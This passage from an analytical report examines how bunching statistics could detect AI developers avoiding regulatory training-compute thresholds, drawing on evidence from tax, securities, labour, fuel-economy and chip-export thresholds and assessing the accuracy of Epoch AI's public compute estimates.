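If the density is the same on both sides and m cases fall within the smoothing range on each side, this simplifies to √(9.6/m). With 1,000 cases on each side, the test can detect a density 1.2 times as high on one side as on the other, at the usual 5% level. With 100 cases the ratio has to be about 1.8, and with 10, nearly 7. The formula is an approximation for large samples, and ten cases are probably too few for it to hold. The smallest samples in McCrary's simulations had 1,000 observations. In those, the test falsely detected a jump about 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

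Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma later developed a version that doesn't need a histogram, described in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018). Researchers only have to choose the width of the smoothing range, whereas earlier versions also required a bin width. Like McCrary's test, the new version compares separate estimates from the two sides of the cutoff.

Density tests can miss avoidance. McCrary points out that they may fail unless everyone who responds to the threshold moves in the same direction. Suppose teachers mark down some pupils who would benefit from summer school and mark up an equal number who would not. Many scores change, but the density stays smooth at the pass mark. Similarly, if a compute threshold led some developers to shrink their runs and as many others to enlarge theirs for prestige, the test would miss both responses. Safety margins can also hide avoidance.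 If developers who avoid 10^25 FLOP aim for 8 × 10^24, the density falls at that lower level, and there may be no jump at the threshold itself. A bunching estimate with a wide enough window would still detect the cluster.

A test may also find no jump because it has too little data to detect one. Fitzgerald (2024) proposes reversing the burden of proof with an equivalence test, in which the researcher must show that any jump is smaller than a size chosen as negligible. Fitzgerald applied it to 45 tests, using data from 36 publications. In over 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50% at the cutoff.

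### Does bunching reveal the size of the response?

The main dispute about the method is over how to infer an elasticity from a cluster. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved that without assumptions about people's preferences, the amount of bunching contains no information about how strongly they respond. A large cluster at a kink may form because people respond strongly to tax or because many of them would have earned slightly more than that amount anyway, and the size of the cluster alone can't distinguish between the two.

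Suppose 24 training runs sit exactly at a threshold. If the counterfactual distribution had 60 runs per bin just above the threshold, those 24 would have come from a band reaching about 10% above it. With 30 runs per bin, the band would reach about 20% above it, which would mean developers were willing to cut their runs by about twice as much. The observed data can't show which density is right, because the threshold has changed the distribution of runs around it.

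The curve in step 3 appears to supply the missing number. Blomquist and colleagues call this extrapolation, because the data outside the window don't determine the density inside it. Saez's estimator in effect assumes that the density of preferences follows a straight line across the gap, and the Danish method assumes a polynomial. Defenders reply that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. But the width of the gap depends on the elasticity, which the researcher is trying to estimate, so the researcher can't tell beforehand whether the gap is short enough.

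To show how much the choice matters, the critics reanalysed American tax returns from the 1960s around a kink where the tax rate rose from zero to about 16%. They also calculated bounds on the elasticity under the weaker assumption that the density of preferences inside the window stays between its values at the two edges.

| Window on each side of the kink | Saez's method | Polynomial method | Bounds |
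|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
| $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

Widening the window from $1,000 to $4,000 more than quadruples the estimate from Saez's method, and the bounds become too wide to be very useful. Researchers usually choose the window by looking at a chart.

Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, accept that a kink alone cannot determine the elasticity, but they find that mild assumptions can narrow the range considerably. One of their methods sets upper and lower bounds on the elasticity by limiting how steeply the density of the underlying trait can rise or fall. For married, self-employed Americans near the kinks of a tax credit for low earners, Saez's method gives an elasticity of 0.77. With a conservative limit on the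 slope, the lower bound is 0.48. Another method, which predicts what people would have earned from their personal characteristics, gives 0.55. The methods agree much better for unmarried self-employed taxpayers. Bertanha and colleagues recommend routinely running all of them, because an estimate that barely changes between them depends little on any one assumption.

They also show that economists can identify the elasticity from a notch, but not from a kink, because the width of the empty range above the notch depends on how strongly people respond. Blomquist and colleagues agree that this works for the standard model of preferences, but consider it irrelevant in most applications because real data seldom have an empty range. Kleven and Waseem found fewer people above the Pakistani notches but no large empty ranges, which supports Blomquist and colleagues on this point.

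The best reply is to find data from a time or place without the threshold. Even Blomquist and colleagues accept this kind of evidence, and a 2017 version of their paper shows that changes in the tax schedule can identify the elasticity if the distribution of preferences stays the same. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* shows how to use such a reference distribution to check the assumption behind the curve, and notes that economists already make these comparisons informally.

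Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues had unusually good data on bunching in *Production vs Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*. Pakistani companies paid either a profit tax or a turnover tax, whichever was higher, which created a kink where profits were 1.43% of turnover. The excess mass at that point was 4.4 times the height of the fitted curve. In 2008 the government dropped the turnover tax, and the excess fell to 0.02. The tax applied again at the old rate by 2009, and in 2010 the government doubled the rate. This moved the kink to 2.86%, and the cluster moved there too. Waseem's thesis includes these results. It is hard to explain the companies' behavior by anything but the tax. In Denmark, the cluster similarly followed the top tax cutoff from year to year and did not simply rise with prices or wages.

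Some questions can be answered without an elasticity. Moore shows that the observed distribution of incomes is enough to calculate how moving a bracket threshold would affect tax revenue. Testing whether AI developers avoid a threshold doesn't require an elasticity either, and the critique mostly doesn't apply to it, because Blomquist and colleagues agree that a cluster at a kink proves some response if the distribution would otherwise be smooth. Their objection applies fully to predictions, such as how many more developers would shrink their runs if compliance costs doubled.

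### What the data must provide

Every version of the method assumes that the counterfactual distribution is smooth near the threshold. If runs would cluster below 10^25 FLOP anyway, for technical or commercial reasons, the calculation wrongly attributes that cluster to the law. Data from before the law can help, but only if the researcher knows when developers learned of the threshold and the distribution has not changed much since. In Denmark, prices rose by 2% to 3% a year, whereas the compute of notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which would shift the distribution in the worked example by six bins every year. A researcher who compares years would have to correct for that growth, and an error in the correction could easily be larger than the bunching.

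The next difficulty is the small number of training runs. Kleven and Waseem had about four million tax returns, and even the study of Pakistani companies had 24,290 yearly records. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* lists an exact binomial test as an alternative for small samples. If the density is smooth, a run very close to the threshold is about as likely to fall below it as above it. Chance would then put at least seven of nine such runs below the threshold 9% of the time, and at least eight of nine 2% of the time, so only the second result would be significant at the 5% level. With four runs or fewer, the test cannot reach that level even if all of them are below the threshold. The researcher also has to fix the range around the threshold before looking at the data, because with so few cases a slightly different range can change the result.

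The method also needs precise measurements. Suppose that in the worked example a third of the compute estimates were one bin too low, a third were correct and a third were one bin too high. The count just below the threshold would fall from 66 to about 45, and the count just above it would rise from 24 to 40. Errors of one bin, a factor of 1.26, would hide most of the drop at the threshold. About 11 of the 24 extra runs would still appear below the threshold, spread over two bins.

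Economists have mostly studied a related problem, in which people aim for a cutoff and miss. If the misses are small, researchers can leave out a window around the cutoff. For clusters that spread over a range, Bertanha and colleagues point to a filtering method that Cattaneo, Jansson, Ma and Slemrod proposed in 2018. Errors in the compute estimates are harder to handle because they can move a run to the wrong side of the threshold or outside the omitted window. To correct for them, researchers would need to know roughly how large the errors are and whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

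## Bunching found at other regulatory thresholds

Economists developed bunching methods for income tax, but a compute threshold is more like rules that apply only to companies or products above a certain size. Researchers have found bunching at several such thresholds. Most of their studies cover thousands of companies or products, each with a recorded size, so they show how large the response to a legal threshold can be and what form it takes.

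### Disclosure rules for US companies

The closest parallel is in US securities law. A company's public float is the market value of the shares not held by its managers, directors or large shareholders. When the float passes certain levels, the company has to disclose more or pay for extra audits. As with a compute threshold, the added duties take effect all at once, and a company can avoid them by staying somewhat smaller than it would like.

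*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) studies three thresholds using the floats of listed US companies, taken from their annual reports for 1994 to 2018. In the table, the marginal company is the one with the largest float that still finds it worthwhile to reduce its float to the threshold.

| Public float | What companies avoid by staying below | Years with the rule | Years without it | Float of the marginal company | Companies that don't respond |
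|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | 1994–2007 | 2009–2018 | $27.0 million | 48% |
| $75 million | Checks on internal financial controls, earlier filing | 2003–2007 | 1994–2002 | $94.5 million | 78% |
| $700 million | Loss of lighter rules for newly listed companies | 2012–2018 | 1997–2011 | $838.3 million | 53% |

The number of companies fell sharply just above each threshold in the years when its rule applied, but the distribution was smooth in other years. Ewens and colleagues also tested placebo thresholds at $15 million, $60 million and $500 million, where no rule begins, and found no bunching. Because these are also round numbers, a preference for round figures probably doesn't explain the bunching at the real thresholds.

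The samples include only companies that could still gain from staying below the threshold. Ewens and colleagues counted only companies that had been below $700 million the year before, because a newly listed company that loses the lighter rules at that level can't get them back. A study of the Californian compute threshold would likewise need to separate newcomers from companies that are already frontier developers.

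The researchers compared companies just below each threshold with those just above it to see how companies kept their floats down. Those below had taken on more debt, by 1 to 12 percentage points of their assets, and had paid out more to shareholders. They also released more bad news in the quarter when the float is measured under the law, but not in the following one. Investment hardly differed between the two groups. The companies below had avoided the duties by rearranging their finances, whereas a developer that really shrinks a training run ends up with a weaker model.

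Companies did not visibly respond to a small benefit. From 2007, those with floats below $700 million had 15 extra days to file their reports, but they did not start to bunch just below that threshold until 2012, when the lighter rules for new companies came in. Similarly, an established AI developer might not shrink a training run to avoid writing one more transparency report.

Estimating a dollar cost from the clusters takes stronger assumptions. The published version, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), puts the cost of each set of rules at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. The 2022 draft put it at 0.6% to 0.8% of the value of the whole firm. Although the percentages have different bases, the change suggests that the cost estimate is much less stable than the finding that companies bunch. Both versions infer the cost from how much a company loses by carrying more debt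 than it would choose.

### A second study of the $75 million threshold

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) examined the $75 million threshold with a larger set of filings and found less bunching. The data contain 160,988 yearly floats from 23,719 companies and other reporting entities, including about 21,800 floats between $50 million and $150 million. The paper found no detectable bunching before 2003. From 2003 to 2015, the data show 1,272 floats between $66 million and $75 million, compared with 1,121 predicted by the fitted curve. The excess of 151 is about 13% of the predicted number, or roughly 12 companies a year.

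Every company that moved below the threshold should have left a gap above it, but the missing mass above was only 56, compared with an excess of 151 below. Dharmapala calls the mismatch difficult to explain. Using the distribution from before 2003 as the counterfactual, scaled so that the two sides balance, reduced the excess to 107.

Both studies find that companies avoided the threshold, but Dharmapala estimates that they were willing to cut their floats by up to $1.2 million to stay under it, while Ewens and colleagues estimate $19.5 million. Part of the difference arises because Dharmapala's calculation assumes that every company responded to the threshold. If only 22% did, the $1.2 million would become about $5.5 million. Ewens and colleagues also looked only at the years up to 2007, when avoidance was probably strongest. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the studies'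 different samples and estimators.

Some companies also had a reason to exceed $75 million, because until 2007 companies below that level could not use a simplified form for selling new shares. Dharmapala notes that this may have hidden some of the avoidance. The effect was probably small, because such share sales are uncommon. A developer's wish to be seen at the frontier might similarly hide some avoidance at a compute threshold.

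The bunching faded. Of the 151 excess observations, 146 came from 2003 to 2009 and only five from 2010 to 2015. Compliance may have become cheaper as accountants and lawyers gained experience. Companies may also have stayed small at first because they feared that the rules for larger ones would get stricter. Ewens and colleagues still infer a cost at this threshold from data for 2008 to 2018, so the findings for the later years conflict. A separate dataset from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, gives Dharmapala's result some support, as it shows little visible bunching between 2009 and 2020.

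If AI developers follow the same pattern, avoidance will be strongest in the first years of a law, when researchers have the fewest runs to examine. Companies also outgrow thresholds. Most companies in the study by Ewens and colleagues stayed just below the threshold for only a few years. AI developers would probably cross sooner, because their training compute grows much faster.

### Real changes and changed reports

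When companies cluster just below a threshold in the records, they may have reported lower figures without becoming smaller. The best-known example of such a cluster is in France, where many labour laws apply to firms with 50 or more employees. Among other duties, these firms must set up a profit-sharing scheme and a works council to represent staff.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, fitted a model of how firms choose their size to data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the rules imposed a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The model treats a firm's recorded size as its true size.

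Later work casts doubt on that. Far more French firms report 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns, according to IPP, a French policy research institute. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, examined how firms measure their workforce and how the authorities check it. They concluded that a significant proportion of firms deliberately report too few employees, and that compliance with the law depends on the declared number, not the actual one. They blame complex rules and weak oversight, and urge caution about estimates of the threshold's cost that assume firms fully obey the law, as the 2.3% estimate does.

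Suppose that 100 firms would each have 52 employees without the law, but all of them report 49. If the reports are true, the law has eliminated 300 jobs. If they are false, no jobs have been lost, but 5,200 people work without the works council that the law requires. A chart of reported sizes would look the same in both cases, so it would be good evidence that firms avoid the law but poor evidence of the law's economic cost.

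In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunch just below that amount. Their data come from financial statements and, according to an earlier paper, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, cover practically every Spanish firm from 1999 to 2007. In another early version, they calculate that the marginal firm cuts its reported revenue by up to 7.5%, so a firm with almost €6.5 million in sales might report just under €6 million.

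The Spanish data offer some clues about whether firms really sold less or only hid sales. Selling less would reduce a firm's need for material and labour, but hiding sales would not. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found what they call suggestive evidence that firms below the threshold also misreported those costs, which points towards tax evasion. The bunching was also stronger in industries where transactions leave more of a paper trail, so closer monitoring is more likely to uncover hidden sales. The main weakness of this evidence is that no one outside the firms knows their true revenue.

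Companies can also lower a reported figure without lying if the law leaves room for judgement. For public float, a company must decide which large shareholders count as insiders. The usual cutoff is 10% of the shares, but some companies use 5%. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study by the accounting researcher Gao, which covered 716 companies from 2003 to 2006. Companies that expected higher compliance costs counted more shares as belonging to insiders, which lowered their reported floats. Ewens and colleagues found no change in the share of stock that insiders held. The two results are compatible because a company can reclassify a shareholder without any shares changing hands.

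AI developers could respond in all of these ways, by training a smaller model, understating the compute they used, or interpreting the counting rules so that some operations are left out of the total. Each response would put the recorded figure below the threshold. The French researchers could compare several measures of a firm's size, but outsiders rarely have a second measure of a training run.

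### Cars and chips designed to a threshold

Bunching is easiest to see when engineers choose a product's specifications. Japan's fuel-economy target falls in steps as a car's weight rises, so a manufacturer can qualify for a lower target by making a car slightly heavier. As a result, cars cluster just above each weight threshold.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that Japan's fuel-economy standard, which loosened in steps as weight increased, made cars heavier. Their 2014 working paper covers all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, with 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year and weights to the nearest 10 kilograms. More than twice as many versions were at the steps as at nearby weights. In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, and the clusters moved to the new steps. Ito and Sallee estimated that manufacturers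 had made 10% of the cars heavier, by 110 kilograms on average.

Their count gives a rare version of a car as much weight as a best-seller. Versions of the same car model also share many parts, so the data contain fewer independent design decisions than cars. Counts of AI models have the same problem when a developer releases several models from one project. In the Japanese data, manufacturers also responded before the year they had to meet the standard, as AI developers might do before a law takes effect.

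US export controls on AI chips provide an even clearer case. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both, with a score of 4,992 and a speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

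A month later, Nvidia announced the A800 for the Chinese market. It had the same processing power as the A100 but a slower link. The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed in 2023. That October, the department dropped the condition on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. The A800 and H800 were now over the limit, and so was the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, which has 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090.

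| Chip for China | Specification | Limit at launch | Original chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 400 GB per second | 600 GB per second | A100: 600 |
| H800 | 400 GB per second | 600 GB per second | H100: 900 |
| RTX 4090D | Score of about 4,700 | 4,800 | RTX 4090: about 5,280 |

The RTX 4090D is only 2% below its limit, while the A800 and H800 are a third below theirs. The links on the A800 and H800 are made up of channels that carry 50 gigabytes per second each. The A100 has twelve channels and the A800 has eight, although eleven would have kept the A800 under the limit. A company that designs to a threshold may therefore leave a wide margin, and a test that looked only at the 10% below each limit would find the RTX 4090D but miss the other two.

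Nvidia published exact specifications, made these versions only for China and sold the original chips elsewhere. The originals therefore show what the products would have looked like without the rule, so we can see Nvidia's response without fitting a curve. Nvidia also had much more at stake than compliance costs, since it could have lost the ability to sell a product in China if the product crossed the limit.

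A training run usually has no such counterpart. The nearest equivalent would be a developer releasing a smaller model in Europe than elsewhere, with the training compute of both on record. One well-documented case like this would be better evidence of avoidance than several unrelated models just below 10^25 FLOP.

### How AI training differs

| Case | Number of cases | Precision of the measure | What is at stake at the threshold |
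|---|---|---|---|
| US public float | About 21,800 yearly floats from $50 million to $150 million | Exact dollar figures, with some discretion over who is an insider | 1.2% to 1.8% of market value |
| French headcount | All French firms, 1995–2007 | Whole employees, but firms misreport | Equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour |
| Spanish revenue | Nearly all firms, 1999–2007 | Exact reported sums, but firms can hide sales | Closer tax monitoring |
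| Japanese cars | About 17,700 versions over 13 years | 10 kilograms | An easier or harder fuel-economy target |
| Nvidia's chips | 3 | Exact published specifications | Sales in China |
| AI training | Probably dozens of models near the thresholds | Often an outside estimate | About $1 million to $1.4 million per model, by The Future Society's estimate |

The small number of models is a serious obstacle. Dharmapala considers even 161,000 observations relatively few for a bunching study. Suppose AI developers avoided a threshold as much as American companies avoided the $75 million float, so that the range just below the threshold held 13% more models than expected. If the expected number were ten, the excess would be one or two models, while chance alone would typically move the count by about three. For a 13% excess to be statistically significant at the 5% level, the expected number would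 have to be slightly more than 200.

Precision matters just as much. The marginal companies in the table of disclosure thresholds were 8%, 26% and 20% above the lines they avoided, and an outside estimate of training compute can easily be wrong by more than that. The chip figures are exact, so three products are enough to reveal the pattern.

The incentive to stay below a compute threshold can be measured against the developer's value or the cost of the training run. For a developer worth $1 billion, a compliance cost of $1 million is 0.1% of its value, far less than the 1.2% to 1.8% in the disclosure study. But it is about 14% of the cost of a run at 10^25 FLOP, at the rental prices Heim and Koessler used. The comparison with run cost is more useful for predicting avoidance. The simple model's 21% limit for the American threshold is close to the 20% that Ewens and colleagues found at $700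 million.

Their findings also suggest that many developers would not respond. In the example with 20 runs in each factor of ten of compute, full avoidance would have moved about four runs below the European threshold. If the shares of non-responders were the same as at the three disclosure thresholds, only one or two runs would move below the European threshold, and fewer than one below the American threshold. Developers can control their compute much better than companies can control their share prices, so more of them might respond, but that would add at most two or three runs at the European threshold.

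## How accurate public compute estimates are

Avoidance would probably move only a few training runs across a threshold, so detecting it requires accurate compute figures for individual models. Most public figures come from Epoch AI. In November 2026 its database covered 3,731 AI models and gave training compute for 1,429 of them, or 38%. The best of these figures are probably accurate to within about 10%, while the worst could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

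### Where the figures come from

Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and explained how it reached each conclusion. The table sorts the models by method.

| Method | Example | Estimate (FLOP) | Models on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total published by the developer | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Parameters and training tokens | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7 |
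| Hardware and training time | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3 |
| Stated cost | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Benchmark scores | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7 |
| Mixed evidence, comparison or judgement | o3 | None | 13 |

Inflection AI, a start-up, stated the total training compute for Inflection-2 when it announced the model. Epoch AI does not cite a published total for any other model on the list.

When a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch AI can estimate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, as in the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. It prefers this method to a hardware calculation, which usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

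A hardware calculation multiplies the number of chips by the training time, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that they actually achieve. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an early image model from OpenAI. One version, iGPT-L, took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips, and a V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second:

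2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The utilisation of 0.3 is an assumption. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, and that difference alone can put an estimate above or below a threshold. A cluster that could have performed 2.5 × 10^25 operations at full speed would have performed 7.5 × 10^24 at 30% and 1.25 × 10^25 at 50%. The database has a utilisation figure for only 63 models. For GPT-4, even the hardware and training time come from secondhand reports.

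Compute estimates based on model size and training data can agree closely with estimates based on chip-hours when a developer publishes enough for both. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. It also reported 1.72 million chip-hours, which give 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The two results differ by 9%. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, list agreement between methods as a possible way to verify a developer's own figure.

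Estimating compute from cost requires one more assumption, the price of computing time. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by the cloud provider Scaleway's rates. Suppose a developer reports spending $20 million on computing time, using chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% utilisation. The estimate is 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, but 9.6 × 10^24 at $3, just below the European threshold of 10^25.

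Developers' statements about cost are also vague. According to Epoch AI, comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI estimates from this that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which covers nearly the whole range between the European and American thresholds. Epoch AI's list gives a single figure of 3.4 × 10^25, near the middle of the estimate on a logarithmic scale.

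Epoch AI gave no figure for eight of the 13 models in the last row of the table. It placed OpenAI's o3 above the threshold because o3 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had enough chips for a run of that size.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

If a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can make an imputed estimate of a model's training compute, based on the model's scores on standard tests (benchmarks). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to find how much compute would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

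The S shape makes high scores less informative about compute. If a curve rises from 25% at 10^24 FLOP to 75% at 10^26, one extra percentage point corresponds to about 9% more compute near a score of 50%, but about 55% more near 95%. Small differences in how two companies run the same test can therefore change the estimate a lot once models do well on it.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. In one round, it left out three Llama 3 models together.

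| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
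| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama model each used between 6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated more than 10^25 for both. Five of the seven estimates were too high, though seven are too few to show that the method is biased upward.

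The test may also understate the method's errors for companies that don't publish training details, which are the companies Epoch AI needs it for. Epoch AI could only test the method on models with known compute, and most of those come from developers that do publish details. Companies that keep their methods secret may get more or less out of each operation than the curves assume.

Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores become less accurate over time, because better training methods let newer models achieve the same scores with less compute. Epoch AI therefore did not estimate compute this way for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it had estimated and whose figure would probably have been too high. Epoch AI also leaves out reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute on each answer and may therefore score higher than their training compute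 would suggest.

Imputed estimates are particularly poor evidence about avoidance because they are inferred from a model's scores. If a developer planned a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, cut it to 9 × 10^24 because of the law, and fully compensated with better training data, its model would score as well as originally planned. The imputed estimate would then be near 1.3 × 10^25 and would not show the cut. The database records the method behind each figure, so a researcher can exclude imputed estimates.

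### What the confidence labels mean

The database labels each model by how uncertain its figures are. Epoch AI tells general readers that "Confident" means accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30 (31 in the current documentation). According to Epoch AI's changelog, the labels have represented 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one estimate in ten.

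An estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could then mean any of the following:

| Label | Lower end (FLOP) | Upper end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 9.0 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

The range extends well past the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP even at the highest level of confidence, and at the lowest level it also includes the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

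The labels are coarse, however. "Confident" covers both estimates for models whose developers published everything, which Epoch AI thinks have little room for error, and estimates from hardware that required a guess about utilisation. Each label also reflects whichever is most uncertain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a poor label because its developer kept the parameter count secret. A researcher who reads the notes for each model could find some compute estimates that are much more precise than their labels suggest.

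In the 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI rated nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It also named 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

### How a convention can move a model

Compute estimates can depend heavily on the estimator's judgement, as they did for Inflection-2.5, the successor to Inflection-2. Inflection AI said the model had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24, or 16% below the European threshold. But Inflection AI had reported 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2, and Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and recorded 1.0 × 10^25.

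That was a reasonable decision, but the benchmark results don't prove it, since Inflection AI could have improved its methods and used less compute. The figure of 8.4 × 10^24 is no more certain, because it is 40% of an uncertain estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 19% more than estimated, the same calculation would give exactly 10^25.

In a bunching test, the lower figure would add a model to the range just below the threshold, while the recorded figure puts it exactly on the boundary between two bins. The EU's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's list includes models at 10^25, so the two Inflection models would count as below the threshold under the EU's definition and above it under Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also rounds its figures to two digits, so a listed 1.0 × 10^25 could be an estimate anywhere from 9.95 × 10^24, just below the threshold, to 1.05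 × 10^25. Perhaps two models are expected in the range just below the threshold, so the choice of figure, definition and rounding can change the test's result.

An error in one estimate can spread to others. Epoch AI's calculation for Inflection-2.5 depends on its figure for GPT-4, so revising that figure would change both. Epoch AI's reasoning about Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 likewise starts from an estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single mistake could therefore shift the estimates for several models in the same direction and create or remove a small cluster.

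### Compute after pretraining

Most training compute traditionally went into pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Developers then post-train the model, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The formula C ≈ 6ND omits post-training compute when D counts only pretraining tokens.

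A model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed 10^25 in total if post-training added a little over 11%. Leaving out post-training always makes the estimate too low, which could create a false cluster of models below the threshold.

Epoch AI describes its main compute field as the total of pretraining and fine-tuning, but says in its estimation guide that fine-tuning compute goes into a separate field. That field has a value for only 260 models, or 7% of the database. DataHub's copy of the March 2026 version also has a separate column for post-training compute, and its file on frontier models has another for the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A researcher would have to check the notes for each model near a threshold to see what its total includes.

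### Which models are missing

Many analyses use only the models that Epoch AI considers notable, which numbered 1,128 in November 2026. According to Epoch AI, a model can qualify through more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, historical importance or a high training cost. Staff can also add other models they consider notable.

The cost rule could distort a bunching test. A model qualifies by cost if training it cost at least $1 million or 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If every developer paid the same price for compute, 1% of the cost would mean 1% of the FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run as of September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cutoff would be near 5 × 10^24. A run of 10^27 FLOP would raise the cutoff to 10^25, the European threshold. Models just above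 the threshold would then qualify automatically, but those just below it would have to qualify in some other way, so the list would leave some of them out and could hide real bunching.

Two other Epoch AI practices have a similar effect. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI prefers to include the one that used the most compute, so smaller versions are more likely to be missing. When it compiled its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it searched mainly for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above the threshold, so the search was more thorough above the threshold than below it.

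Epoch AI also takes time to add new models, usually days for the most prominent ones but sometimes months for less prominent ones. Because of this lag, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast based on the notable models, used data from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024. A study of the compute thresholds can't leave out recent years, because it has to cover the period since the laws took effect.

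Developers also disclose less than they used to, which is a more lasting problem. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), a study of environmental reporting, examined the models Epoch AI lists as notable. By the first quarter of 2025, the developers of most new ones had released neither environmental data nor enough information for outsiders to estimate it, such as training compute or the model's weights (its trained parameters).

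*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information and found that training compute was one of the subjects they were least open about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though some of the companies and questions had changed. Regardless of the scoring, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs became less open about compute, disclosing 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 but giving no figure in 2025.

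*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives the most recent count of models with compute estimates. In a sample of 62 models up to 12 August 2026, all 35 with downloadable weights had an estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models (70%) had none, including every closed model released in 2026. Costa chose the sample for a study of forecasting and warns that it is not a census, so the 70% figure may not hold for all closed models. But the leading American companies, which are the most likely to be near 10^26 FLOP, mostly release closed models.

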